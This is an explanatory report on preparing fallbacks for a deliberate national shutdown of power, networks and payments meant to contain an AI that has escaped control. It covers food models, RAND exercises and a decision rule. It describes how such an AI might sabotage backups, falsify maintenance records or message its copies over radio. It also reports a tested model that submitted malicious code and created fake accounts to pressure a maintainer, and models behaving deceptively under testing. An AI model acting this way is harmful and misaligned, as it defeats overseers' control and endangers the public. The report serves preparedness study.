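| Credit between businesses | Paper records, long-standing relationships | About a month | Unpaid invoices |
| Credit for households | Shopkeepers who know their customers | Months in 1970, perhaps a week or two today | Distrust, and shops that can't restock |

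Combining several fallbacks would help because they run out for different reasons. A Swedish household with two updated cards and the recommended cash might be able to keep buying food for about two weeks. That would cover the shorter outages that neutralization could require, but not a search lasting months. The Swedish agreement covers only seven days. After that, a temporary state guarantee for shops' stored payments might persuade some shops to keep selling.

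In a longer shutdown, the payment system is the obvious candidate for an exemption. Engineers could build a separate network that let terminals exchange payment messages and reach nothing else. Domestic services in Iran have run for three months behind a closed network border. But a payment network connects nearly every shop and bank in a country, so a government would have to build and test it beforehand, and investigators would have to establish very early that the AI wasn't already in it.

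## Models of months without electricity or industry

The payment fallbacks would last a few weeks at best. No modern country has gone months without electricity or industry nationwide, so researchers can only estimate what would happen. The best-known estimate, that up to 90 percent of Americans would die within a year, comes from the debate over electromagnetic pulses and has much weaker support than its frequent use suggests. Agricultural researchers have since built more careful models of harvests and food trade, but these mostly describe the later stages of a disaster, and an outage could kill many people in its first month.

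### Where the 90 percent figure came from

Congress created the EMP Commission, a panel of nine experts, through a defence law for 2001 to assess the threat from a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. The panel published an overview in 2004 and a longer study of civilian systems, *Critical National Infrastructures*, in 2008. The 2008 study warns that a pulse could black out much of the grid at once, and notes that some grid equipment took up to a year to obtain even in normal times. One passage, reproduced in The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die*, warns that "many people may ultimately die" in cities and suburbs for lack of basic necessities, but gives no percentage.

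At a House Armed Services Committee hearing in July 2004, Roscoe Bartlett, a Maryland Republican who had pressed for the Commission's creation, repeated its witnesses' description of a pulse as "a large continental time machine" that would set American technology back a century. *Millions of Americans Could Die* concludes from this comparison that two-thirds or more of the population could die, because the United States had 110 million people in 1922, about a third of today's number.

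In July 2008 Bartlett told the House Armed Services Committee about an unpublished novel, William Forstchen's *One Second After*, in which a nuclear weapon explodes 300 miles above Nebraska. A year later, 90 percent of Americans are dead and New York City has 25,000 people left. Bartlett asked whether this was realistic, and William Graham, the Commission's chairman, replied, "We think that is in the correct range." Graham reasoned that, although the country had no experience of such a loss, about 30 million people, 10 percent of the population, could probably survive in a basically rural economy (hearing transcript: *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack*, 2009).

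Graham's answer seems to be the closest to an official source for the figure, but advocates usually cite the Commission's reports. The National Interest's *The Threat of EMP Attack is Very Real* attributes the 90 percent to them, as does a private task force report examined in Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2023). In 2025 Forstchen himself credited a Commission estimate, according to AllSides' *Author* (2025), but the Commission's chairman had endorsed the number when a congressman read it out from Forstchen's novel. Forstchen may have heard similar estimates from people around the Commission while he was writing, so it's hard to establish who proposed the figure first.

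Critics have mostly attacked this history. *Popular Mechanics* wrote that the claim was "directly pulled from a science fiction novel", a line that the conservative media-criticism site NewsBusters quotes and disputes. The line is slightly unfair to Graham, who gave an argument of his own. The National Interest's *The World Won't End* quotes an analyst, Singer, who says the scenario appeals to enthusiasts because the electronics fail "but the guns still work".

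### Does the reasoning hold up?

Graham takes the population of an earlier rural America as the most that the country could feed without modern infrastructure. About 30 million people lived in the United States around 1860, but the population was growing fast and settlers were still opening up farmland, so the country could have fed more. However, Americans in 1860 had horses, hand tools, wells and the skills to use them, which most Americans today lack. The comparison therefore probably underestimates how much food the land could produce and overestimates how well people today could live off it without modern infrastructure.

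According to CBN News' *Novelist, Expert Says Potential Nuclear EMP Attack Isn't Just Fiction*, Peter Vincent Pry, the Commission's chief of staff, assumed that the country had 30 days of food in reserve and couldn't irrigate its crops without electric pumps, and concluded that 90 percent of the population would probably die within one or two years. His estimate holds only if farmers harvest almost nothing or almost none of the harvest reaches anyone. He was less specific in a report to the Commission, *Nuclear EMP Attack Scenarios and Combined-Arms Cyber Warfare* (Pry, 2017), where he wrote that potential adversaries understand that "millions could die".

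*Life Without Electricity* (2017) presents storm blackouts as an objective basis for judging the effects of an electromagnetic pulse. But a 90 percent death toll would be about a thousand times the rate in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria, though Puerto Rico had help from the mainland. The 90 percent figure also depends on a very long outage. According to the Washington Examiner's *EMP Commission warns ‘blackout’ of electricity, food, water*, a later Commission report described a national blackout of a year or longer as plausible, partly because a pulse could damage backup generators too. The dispute between Kappenman and NERC over how many transformers would fail in a solar storm is also relevant to how long an outage could last.

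The claim is best read as a guess about the worst case, and no published calculation supports it. Millions of deaths is a much safer estimate for a year-long national blackout, which would still make it the worst disaster in American history.

### The order in which supplies run out

Communications would fail first, as the batteries at mobile masts ran down, and piped water would fail soon after. According to an article reposted by CSIA Report (2008), the United States has about 168,000 drinking-water treatment facilities and 19,000 wastewater plants, so it would be impractical to bring a generator to each one after the power fails. Plants that already have generators would still need diesel and treatment chemicals.

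The 2008 article adds that many families keep several days of food or more. Graham agreed at the hearing that an average city has about three days' supply. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) puts global food reserves, held further up the supply chain, at four to seven months and also estimates how much fuel farmers could draw on. The table combines these figures with Kappenman's estimates for a severe solar storm and some common planning and storage limits.

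| Supply | How long it might last | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile mast batteries | Hours | Typical equipment |
| Piped water | Trouble within several hours | Kappenman's storm model |
| Chilled food and medicines | 12 to 24 hours | Kappenman's storm model |
| Food in a city | About three days | Graham's estimate |
| Hospital generator fuel | Up to about four days at well-prepared hospitals | The 96 hours that American accreditors ask hospitals to plan for |
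| Insulin without a fridge | About four weeks | Usual storage limit |
| American food reserve | About 30 days | CBN News, from Pry |
| World food reserves | Four to seven months | Moersdorf and colleagues |
| Diesel for farm machinery | About 16 months, if farms get all of it | Calculated from Moersdorf and colleagues |

These are rough averages from different places and years. Rationing would make supplies last longer, and panic buying would make them run out sooner. The two estimates of food reserves also count different things, and grain stocks are much larger just after a harvest than just before one.

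Deaths would not follow the order in the table. A person can live for weeks without food but only a few days without water, so once the taps ran dry most people would drink from rivers and ponds contaminated with untreated sewage. Dialysis patients need treatment about three times a week, and each session uses more than 100 litres of purified water. Patients like these would die in the first days and weeks, long before the country ran short of grain. Treated water and the diesel to pump it are therefore more urgent than food stocks.

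### Harvests without fertilizer, fuel or machinery

If the outage continued, the food supply would depend on new harvests. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of how well different regions could withstand global disasters, describes a global catastrophic infrastructure loss as a disruption of infrastructure and industry across a continent or the whole world, most likely through a prolonged blackout. Moersdorf and colleagues modelled how such a loss would affect wheat, rice, maize and soybeans, which provide 57 percent of the calories people eat. Some of the researchers work with the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe.

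They divided the world's farmland into squares, each about nine kilometres wide at the equator. For each crop they then fitted an equation to existing data:

ln(yield) = b₀ + b₁ × nitrogen + b₂ × pesticides + b₃ × irrigation + b₄ × machinery + climate and soil terms

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and each b measures how much yields differ between places that use more or less of an input. Because the equation predicts the logarithm of the yield, the effects multiply. If losing fertilizer and losing machinery would each cut a harvest by 20 percent, losing both would leave 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 percent of it. After estimating the coefficients, the researchers replaced today's inputs with the amounts farmers would have after a disaster.

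In the first year, called phase 1, farmers use up the remaining fuel, fertilizer and pesticides. Industry has stopped making nitrogen fertilizer, but the surplus from a normal year covers about 12 percent of annual use. Pumps that need electricity or diesel have stopped, and people have slaughtered most livestock for food, keeping only cattle to pull ploughs. Tractors still run because the world's diesel stocks, equivalent to about 147 million tonnes of oil, exceed the roughly 111 million tonnes of oil products that farms use in a year. In phase 2, from the second year on, the fuel, fertilizer and pesticides are gone.

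In phase 1, a field that normally gets 150 kilograms of nitrogen fertilizer per hectare gets about 18 kilograms per hectare from the remaining stocks. One working cow for every five hectares adds about 8 kilograms per hectare through its manure, which contains roughly 40 kilograms of nitrogen a year. In phase 2, the field gets only those 8 kilograms.

| Crop | Average loss of yield, phase 1 | Average loss of yield, phase 2 |
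|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37 percent | 48 percent |
| Maize | 30 percent | 48 percent |
| Rice | 32 percent | 35 percent |
| Soybeans | 15 percent | 42 percent |

Soybeans do fairly well at first because they take nitrogen from the air. Yields fall most where farming is most industrial. In North America and Oceania they fall by about 30 percent in phase 1 and 48 percent in phase 2, and parts of Central Europe lose up to 75 percent. African yields fall by about 26 percent, with little difference between the phases, because many farmers there already use few industrial inputs.

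Moersdorf and colleagues expect the real losses to be larger. An earlier estimate, which assumed that yields would return to pre-industrial levels, put the drop at 60 percent. Their model leaves out seeds, and most maize farmers plant hybrids that they must buy again every year. It also compares different places at the same time. A farmer who now manages without tractors or fertilizer has trained animals, suitable tools and seed that does well in poor soil, while a farmer in Iowa who suddenly lost tractors and fertilizer would have none of these. The model also produces some odd results, such as rice yields that rise by more than 10 percent without pesticides.

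The phase 1 figures also depend on severe rationing. Lorries, hospital generators and water pumps run on diesel too, and at normal rates of use the world would burn its stocks in under two months. Farmers would have diesel for a year only if governments took it from nearly everyone else. Officials would have to do this without phones and before they knew how long the outage would last.

Even so, the results cast doubt on the 90 percent claim. American farmers harvest close to 400 million tonnes of maize a year, most of which goes to animals, fuel and export. A person can get a year's calories from a little over 200 kilograms, so half the normal crop could provide enough calories for more than twice the American population. Maize alone is a poor diet, and people would have to plant, harvest, mill and transport it without the usual machines. But this suggests that mass starvation in the United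 States would come mainly from a failure to move food, which governments can prepare for.

### What would happen to food trade

Countries that import much of their food have less room for losses. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) applies the phase 2 yields to a model of trade between countries, in which each country's exports to every customer fall by the same percentage as its harvest. Most countries lose 25 to 50 percent of their food imports. The paper also models a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, in which soot dims the sun and cuts average wheat yields by about as much as in phase 2. Most countries then lose 50 to 100 percent of their imports, because the cold reduces harvests most in the main exporting countries.

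The proportional rule probably makes the infrastructure scenario look milder than it would be. If a country grows 100 tonnes of wheat, eats 70 and exports 30, a 40 percent fall in its harvest leaves it with 60 tonnes. In the model it still exports 18 tonnes and keeps 42, but a real government would probably ban exports, since 60 tonnes is less than its own people eat. Jehn and colleagues expect such bans and call their result the minimum change. Their model also assumes that ships, ports and lorries keep working. They think the loss of transport and machinery could plausibly make an infrastructure collapse worse than the nuclear war they modelled.

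Both models are therefore more useful as lower limits than as forecasts. In both, importers in North Africa and the Middle East would be short of food even if every exporter were generous. A country that shut down alone might still buy food abroad, if it could pay for and unload it.

### Feeding people without factories

ALLFED's researchers have looked for foods that people could produce in a disaster, but many of their ideas depend on working industry. Factories could make protein from natural gas or sugar from wood if soot blocked the sun, but not if the power were off. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) studies a scenario in which the United States loses all its crops and foreign trade but keeps its infrastructure. A plan for that disaster could be nearly useless in a power shutdown, because the factories it relied on would close.

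Moersdorf and colleagues favour simpler methods for an infrastructure collapse. They suggest seaweed, which people can farm with little technology, and leaf protein, which a village could extract itself. People crush green leaves, press out the juice, heat it until the protein curdles, and strain off the curds. They would have to know which leaves are safe, and the process takes a lot of labour to produce a little food. Both foods could supplement grain but are unlikely to replace it.

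Fuel may be easier to replace. A wood gasifier heats wood with too little air to burn it fully, and an engine runs on the gas this releases. Europeans drove hundreds of thousands of vehicles on wood gas during the Second World War. Jehn and colleagues suggest it as a substitute for fossil fuels, along with fitting ships to use wind power. Mechanics would need designs, sheet metal and time to build gasifiers, so a country would benefit from printing and testing instructions in advance. Moersdorf and colleagues list how quickly gasifier production could grow as a topic for research.

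Preparing would cost little compared with the possible losses. *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, a 2021 paper by Denkenberger and others at ALLFED and elsewhere, estimates that protecting the American grid against solar storms and electromagnetic pulses would cost roughly $20 billion, or about $100 billion for the whole world. It rejects storing several years of food as too expensive, too slow, and likely to worsen malnutrition now by raising prices. It recommends a backup plan in case the protection isn't funded or fails. In a drastic containment, the backup plan is worth much more than the protection, because a hardened grid doesn't help people whose own government has switched it off.

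Such a plan would need a way to send instructions. Shortwave radio suits this because its signals bounce off the upper atmosphere, so two stations with batteries and solar panels can communicate across a continent without any infrastructure between them. Its low speed would also make it hard for an AI to copy a large model over the link. A fast shortwave data link carries perhaps 5,000 bits a second, so copying a one-terabyte model would take about 50 years. An AI might still use the radio to send short messages between existing copies, so officials would want trained people to operate the stations and recognise one another's voices or codes.

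### How a deliberate shutdown would differ

The models assume that the infrastructure stays broken, but after drastic containment most of it could restart when the authorities gave the order, provided that the AI had not damaged it. At the 2008 hearing, Graham described a similar goal, which the Commission calls "graceful degradation": systems should fail without permanent damage, so that engineers can restore them while people can still manage without them. His example was the 2003 blackout in North America, when protective equipment worked and power returned within about two days. An orderly shutdown could avoid permanent damage, but whether systems were restored in time would depend on how quickly investigators neutralized the AI.

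This makes the phase 2 harvests irrelevant to a shutdown of a few weeks. Even phase 1 would apply only in part, and the effects would depend heavily on the season. A month without power in December would barely affect a maize field in Iowa, but a month without power in April or May could stop farmers from planting, and they might not be able to plant later that year. Dairy and poultry farms would suffer in any season, because cows need milking every day and large chicken sheds need fans.

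In other ways, a deliberate shutdown could be worse than in the models. In the models, governments share out fuel and fertilizer sensibly from the first day. A government that had cut its own networks would have to do this without its usual databases, phones or payments, and perhaps without the public's trust, since it would have caused the shortage. The disruption could also cross borders faster than a storm's effects if many governments acted together, as containing a widely copied AI would require.

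None of these models covers the outcome that Gruetzemacher raises, in which power returns but networks stay off indefinitely. Fertilizer plants and refineries could then run if their operators had working controls isolated from the networks, and yield losses would be much smaller. But food companies would have to coordinate farms, mills, lorries and shops by paper, radio and, if it still worked, telephone. Gruetzemacher names food, medicine supplies and spare power capacity as priorities for preparation, but researchers have put far more effort into modelling how crops would grow without fertilizer than how supermarkets would operate without software.

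## AI crisis exercises and fallbacks that depend on AI

Models of harvests and trade leave out the officials who would have to order a shutdown and manage its effects. Some evidence about them comes from tabletop exercises, in which participants discuss how to respond to an invented crisis. In the most relevant published series, run by RAND, the players faced AI agents that had escaped human control. They wanted to shut systems down but didn't know which ones, whether they could, or what would happen next. They also asked for backup systems, but some of these run on AI, which makes them harder to rely on in an AI emergency than after a storm.

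### The Robot Insurgency exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the same game over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. The players acted as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on national security, and a facilitator chaired the meeting as national security adviser. After a briefing, the players discussed several courses of action and recommended one to the president.

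The first turn takes place in late 2025 or early 2026. A cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, investigators confirm that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through systems worldwide and started taking over factories. They don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

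| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former senior officials ("principals") | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Only 17 of the 50 players came from government, and 11 of those took part in the last run. Junior analysts made up most of the third group. The results therefore partly reflect what policy researchers think officials would need.

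### What the players asked for

In every run, players first wanted to know who was responsible, because the best response to one culprit ruled out the best response to another. They wanted to deter China from moving on Taiwan if it had attacked, but wanted its help in locking down networks if an AI had escaped. They settled on strengthening cyber defences, isolating suspect data centres and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots and vehicles, which would make sense in either case. None of these steps involves cutting the public's power or networks.

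In all four runs of the exercise, players wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could do so on a wide scale. They had no list of infrastructure to unplug, so they started from the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors. That list includes hospitals, food and water, so it is mainly a guide to what a government should keep running. Some players suggested building physical switches into machines, since a compromised machine might not obey a remote command. Others worried about security and civil rights. Foreign companies would also have to cooperate, because they make many of the machines.

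Players also asked for estimates of the social and economic side effects of their emergency measures. Studies of blackouts and payment failures could provide some of these, but nobody seems to have presented them in a form a committee could use in a two-hour meeting. Without them, fear of further attacks pushed players toward more aggressive action, even when that action would itself be disruptive.

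In the second turn, every group wanted backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care, so that the country could reset whatever the AI had compromised. Players in one run pointed out that the AI would probably have got into much of the world's telecommunications, so the government would need a secure way to coordinate its response. Every group also wanted a way to attack the AI. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Vermeer, who co-wrote the report on the exercises, later concluded that the conditions for using a worldwide pulse were extremely unlikely to be met.

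The two groups that discussed public messaging could not agree on what to ask of the public. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

### What four small groups can show

A game like this is a good way to find questions that nobody has prepared for. If four separate groups all lack a list of what to disconnect, somebody should write one. A two-hour game is also easy to repeat.

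The exercises are much weaker evidence about what leaders would do. Players did not face the consequences of their decisions, and the game ended with a recommendation, so no player saw the second week of a shutdown. RAND wanted to learn which capabilities players wished they had, which made a long list likely. Its own analysts decided which issues had mattered most and adjusted the scenario slightly between runs.

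The second turn also begins when containment has the least chance of working, because the agents have already spread around the world. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. They might have been more willing to shut something down if the agents had reached only five data centres. The game also revealed the culprit after a week. OpenAI connected the July 2026 intrusion to its own models within days, but the models had left records on its systems. Investigators might need much longer if the developer were uncooperative or unknown.

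Smith and colleagues call their findings an initial view. They suggest running the game again with faster attribution or better-protected infrastructure. If groups with better protection recommended a shutdown more often, that would be the first direct evidence that preparation changes the decision. A more realistic exercise would also help, which for a network shutdown might mean taking away the players' phones. Ian West and Keith Gologorsky argue in *Train as you fight* (2026), a commentary on government cyber security, that agencies need realistic, military-style exercises because checklists and response plans don't expose operational blind spots.

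### Drills by companies and governments

Another RAND report, by Somani and colleagues, explains why officials might join the response late. Governments have no common way to recognise a loss of control and rely mostly on developers' own testing and monitoring. Models may behave differently when tested, and anyone can modify an open model without telling its developer. Containment might fail if an AI gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed. The report recommends that developers write escalation procedures, practise them regularly and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. These steps are sensible, but a drill inside an AI company would not test whether a water utility could cope without its network.

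*AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, includes a graded scale that partly supplies the emergency thresholds Somani and colleagues found missing. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in systems already in use, or several research findings that point to the same warning sign. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work and few containment options remain. A government that waited for level 5 would therefore act too late, so someone would have to decide beforehand which measures level 4 justified.

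AI companies are preparing mainly for the political aftermath of a crisis. Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event. They expect a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water, and many people in the industry told her it would come within six to twelve months. Most of the planning is about how to educate members of Congress, who might legislate quickly afterwards. OpenAI said that it runs preparedness exercises on a range of scenarios and doesn't treat them as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment. Drastic containment would stop the same services, but Curi describes no plans for how people would manage without them, though companies may be doing that work separately.

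No government appears to have published an exercise in 2026 about an AI outside human control. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a July exercise in which members of the US House of Representatives played through a crisis over Taiwan with AI-enabled attacks on American infrastructure. China was the adversary, so the players could use diplomacy and deterrence. *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (Aldane, 2026) covers five scenarios of different AI futures that Britain's Government Office for Science published the same month. Officials can use them to find weaknesses in a policy without having to act out the scenarios.

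RAND's players also wanted the government to be able to coordinate quickly with infrastructure owners. CISA already works with many of them, but the White House left it out of its AI task force. Experts in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (Geller, 2026) said the omission could make it harder for the task force to work with infrastructure operators.

### Fallbacks that run on AI

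AI tools would probably help engineers plan repairs after a hurricane, but in an AI emergency authorities might have to switch those tools off first. Even shutting down one developer's models, a much milder step than drastic containment, could disable a fallback when people needed it. Suppose five electricity companies buy software for scheduling repair crews from five suppliers, all of which use the same developer's model. A single shutdown order would stop all five systems, even though they seem independent.

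The AI Kill Switch Act is meant to allow orders to shut down AI. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) describes two more American bills from September, one on standards for controlling AI agents and the other on an emergency button for AI. It advises organisations to plan for the disruption a shutdown would cause to their own work.

The systems that would have to keep running in an emergency already use AI. OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things* lists dashboards that supplement industrial control systems, software that manages loads in real time, and groups of AI agents that support decisions. An operator who loses a dashboard can go back to the older display, but if software has been adjusting loads every few seconds, something else has to take over immediately.

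*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes AI as becoming essential to running the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. It compares this with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet without foreseeing the attacks that followed. AI in turn depends on power, water and telecommunications. In a black start, an operator who needed a distant AI service to restart the grid would rely on a data centre and a network that might have no power until the grid restarted. Generators could keep the data centre running for some days, but not through a long shutdown.

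AI may also perform worst in the crises where people most need help. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that AI systems built to handle ordinary statistical variation struggle with cascading failures, which fall outside the assumptions used in training. They recommend limiting how much an AI may do on its own, with one of four levels of human oversight chosen by the task's complexity, its risk and the severity of a possible failure.

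Pendleton and colleagues recommend that federal and state governments and businesses start applying established digital resilience methods to AI now, because correcting mistakes later could become too expensive. Kolasky's *From Code to Concrete* calls for mapping, hardening and stress-testing the systems that AI relies on. Such a map would also give RAND's players part of the list they lacked.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper by Jackson (2026), comes closer to a plan for fallbacks. Jackson recommends that infrastructure operators keep alternative ways to communicate and a way to rebuild their services without AI, such as manual controls or older systems. He accepts that these would be less efficient and cost money to maintain alongside the automated ones. He warns that if operators redesign a system so that it can't work without AI, its failures will be extremely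 difficult to deal with. He also wants data centres to be able to stop one customer's system without shutting down the whole building. Today, one customer's misbehaving AI can be hard to pick out from the others. Without preparation, he writes, local responders might find it impossible to work out in time what to switch off.

Jackson writes about frequent, moderately damaging accidents and sets aside the most extreme cases. His fallbacks would protect against an AI that makes mistakes, but an AI that tried to sabotage the fallbacks would be a harder problem.

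### Losing the skill to do it by hand

A manual control is useful only if somebody knows how to operate it. Ukrainian engineers restored power by hand in 2015 partly because they were used to working at substations. Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to displace workers gradually, which would leave fewer opportunities for people to step in or reverse course. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem, which is that automation takes over the routine work that keeps operators in practice, then leaves them to handle the rare and difficult cases.

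Evidence on whether AI in particular weakens people's skills is recent and comes mostly from other fields. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced an AI assistant for some examinations. Doctors found precancerous growths in about 28 percent of patients before and 22 percent afterwards. Other changes at the centres might explain part of the drop, and finding growths on a screen is very different from switching a substation. But the drop appeared within months among experienced doctors who still did the work regularly, whereas a control-room operator might go years without balancing a grid by hand.

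The number of trained staff matters as much as their skill. Keeping one person at a substation around the clock takes about 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks, so a company with 200 important substations would need about 840 people, many more than it is likely to have trained. Longer shifts could halve that number for a week or two, but hardly for months. Companies could cover part of the shortfall by training retired staff and office workers in a few simple tasks and by deciding beforehand which substations could go unstaffed.

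### Tampering beforehand

A capable adversary could damage the fallbacks before the shutdown, while they were idle and nobody would notice. Human attackers already do this with backups. In a 2024 survey by the security company Sophos, 94 percent of organisations hit by ransomware said the attackers had tried to compromise their backups, and 57 percent of those attempts succeeded. Sophos sells protection against such attacks, but the tactic is well known. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, writes that adversaries are already working inside industrial systems and mapping how they control physical equipment. He runs Dragos, which sells security for these systems, and co-wrote the analysis of the 2015 attack in Ukraine.

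AI models have shown some of the relevant behaviour. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic and OpenAI models had acted in "novel and potentially deceptive" ways during British government tests. In October the institute explained that an Anthropic model had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted, and it had switched off the model's cyber safeguards for the test. But a backup system that installs updates from such a project could take in malicious code long before an emergency.

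How long a company keeps its backups therefore matters. If it keeps copies for 90 days and an intruder has been inside for 200, the intruder could have altered every copy. The company would need a copy from before the break-in, and restoring it would lose everything that had changed since. The hackers who wiped Kyivstar's servers had been inside for about 200 days. A digital fingerprint can prove that nobody has altered a copy since the company made it, but not that the copy was clean to begin with.

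Copies that update one another are also vulnerable. In 2017, malware called NotPetya destroyed much of the computer network of Maersk, the Danish shipping company. About 150 servers held the records of who could log in and to what, and each copied the others, so Maersk kept no separate backup. The malware wiped all of them except one in Ghana, which happened to be offline because of a power cut. Maersk rebuilt its network from that server.

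Manual fallbacks are harder to tamper with, but an AI could still interfere with them. It could falsify maintenance records so that nobody charges a substation's batteries, or alter the electronic instructions that engineers would print in an emergency. A false reading could lead staff to open the wrong switch. Companies can limit these risks by keeping paper copies of instructions from before the current generation of AI, checking batteries with handheld meters and having two people confirm each important step.

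### The case for narrow, offline systems

Much of this risk is avoidable, because essential services need far less computing than the companies that run them use. The relays that protect power lines and the governors that steady power stations work without general-purpose AI. A program that forecasts electricity demand can run on one server in the control room, and operators would not need to switch it off if a chatbot escaped human control. They could keep narrow AI like this and avoid relying on large models run by others. Gruetzemacher likewise wants resilience spending to reduce what an AI can attack.

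An offline device also limits what a tampering AI can do. A large model needs specialised chips and far more memory than a relay has, so it could not run there. It would have to leave behind a small prewritten program, which could not get help from the model once the networks were down. Engineers might find the program by testing the device or replacing its software. But a small program can still do a lot of harm. Stuxnet reached an Iranian site on portable drives and damaged centrifuges that had no internet connection.

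*Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated CISA attack* (Starks, 2026) reports that CISA's testers broke into two organisations' systems. The water facility quickly detected and isolated the intrusion, which stopped it going further. The government organisation failed to act on its security alerts. A test of two organisations can't show which sector is better prepared, and CISA's testers were probably less persistent than a capable AI would be. But the result shows that an infrastructure operator can stop a competent attack. It also suggests that some of the bodies that would run a shutdown may be easier to penetrate than the services they would shut down.

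Some of the best protection, such as hand-operated valves, water towers and stored fuel, doesn't involve computers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint*, a project on life-safety services, predicts that effective solutions will often come from outside cyber security, and calls for AI experts to work with the people who run power, water and health care. An AI can't hack a water tower itself, though it might be able to operate the pumps and valves connected to it.

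Many security specialists, however, are moving towards using AI for defence. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 report by the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, followed four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. Its 18 recommendations include using AI to defend industrial systems. In every run of RAND's exercise, some players argued that only AI could keep up with AI-enabled attacks, and they may be right. But a defence that runs on a large model would add another dependence, and a containment order might switch it off along with the attacker. Operators could use AI to look for intruders in normal times, provided that their controls still worked without it, which they could check by turning it off for a day.

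Cost is the main obstacle to maintaining fallbacks that don't depend on AI. A utility pays for manual controls and trained staff every year, and may never need them. Jackson warns that companies might hesitate to protect themselves if they expect others not to, since a failure elsewhere could still reach them. A water company that had trained its staff and kept its pumps off the network would still need treatment chemicals. If its supplier's ordering, production and delivery all ran on AI, then in an AI emergency the company could provide safe water only until its stored chemicals ran out.

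## Whether fallbacks make drastic containment more credible

A utility that keeps its manual controls working reduces the harm a shutdown would do to its customers. It's less clear that such preparations would make a government more likely to order a shutdown, or an AI more likely to expect one. If fallbacks did make the threat more credible, it would be mainly because leaders were more willing to give the order. Fallbacks may do little to help a government stop the AI, and some could make stopping it harder.

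### A rule for ordering a shutdown

Suppose p is the probability that the threat is real, L is the loss if nobody acts, e is the share of that loss a shutdown would prevent, and C is the harm the shutdown itself would do. If leaders do nothing, the expected loss is pL. If they order a shutdown, they cause C for certain and still face a possible loss of p(1 − e)L. The shutdown is the better choice when

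p > C / (eL)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that C is 100, L is 1,000 and e is 0.5. The threshold is then 0.2, so leaders should act if they think the chance of a real threat is above one in five. A fallback that halves C lowers the threshold to 0.1. But if the fallback also halves e, because the services it keeps running shelter the AI, the threshold goes back to 0.2. Only the ratios of these numbers matter.

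At a probability of 0.15, for example, doing nothing has an expected loss of 150 and a shutdown without fallbacks has an expected loss of 175, so leaders should hold back. A fallback that halves the harm from the shutdown cuts its expected loss to 125, so they should act. If the fallback also halves the share of the loss that the shutdown prevents, the shutdown's expected loss is 162.5 and they should hold back again.

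Gruetzemacher's rule of thumb is that an incident should threaten about as much damage as the measure would cause. This is the special case in which the threat is certain and the shutdown works completely. He also sets a higher bar by wanting the benefits of acting to "unambiguously" outweigh the risk of doing nothing. If leaders required the expected benefit to be twice the harm, perhaps because voters would blame them for deaths from the shutdown, the threshold would be 0.4 without fallbacks and 0.2 with them.

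The rule is very sensitive to L. Raising L from 1,000 to 10,000 lowers the threshold in the original example to 0.02. For someone who puts no limit on the loss from human extinction, almost any suspicion would justify a blackout. Officials who disagreed about L could therefore reach opposite decisions from the same evidence, whatever fallbacks they had.

### Would lower harm make leaders readier?

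Gruetzemacher expects unprepared leaders to hesitate, because the most severe measures would almost certainly cause a catastrophe. He distinguishes two kinds of resilience. One keeps an AI's escape from becoming irreversible, for instance by giving power stations a physical shutdown that no software can block, or by making robots stop unless people regularly renew their authorisation. The other limits the harm from the response itself. He links leaders' willingness to take severe measures to the second kind, and considers food the easiest place to start because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a catastrophe.

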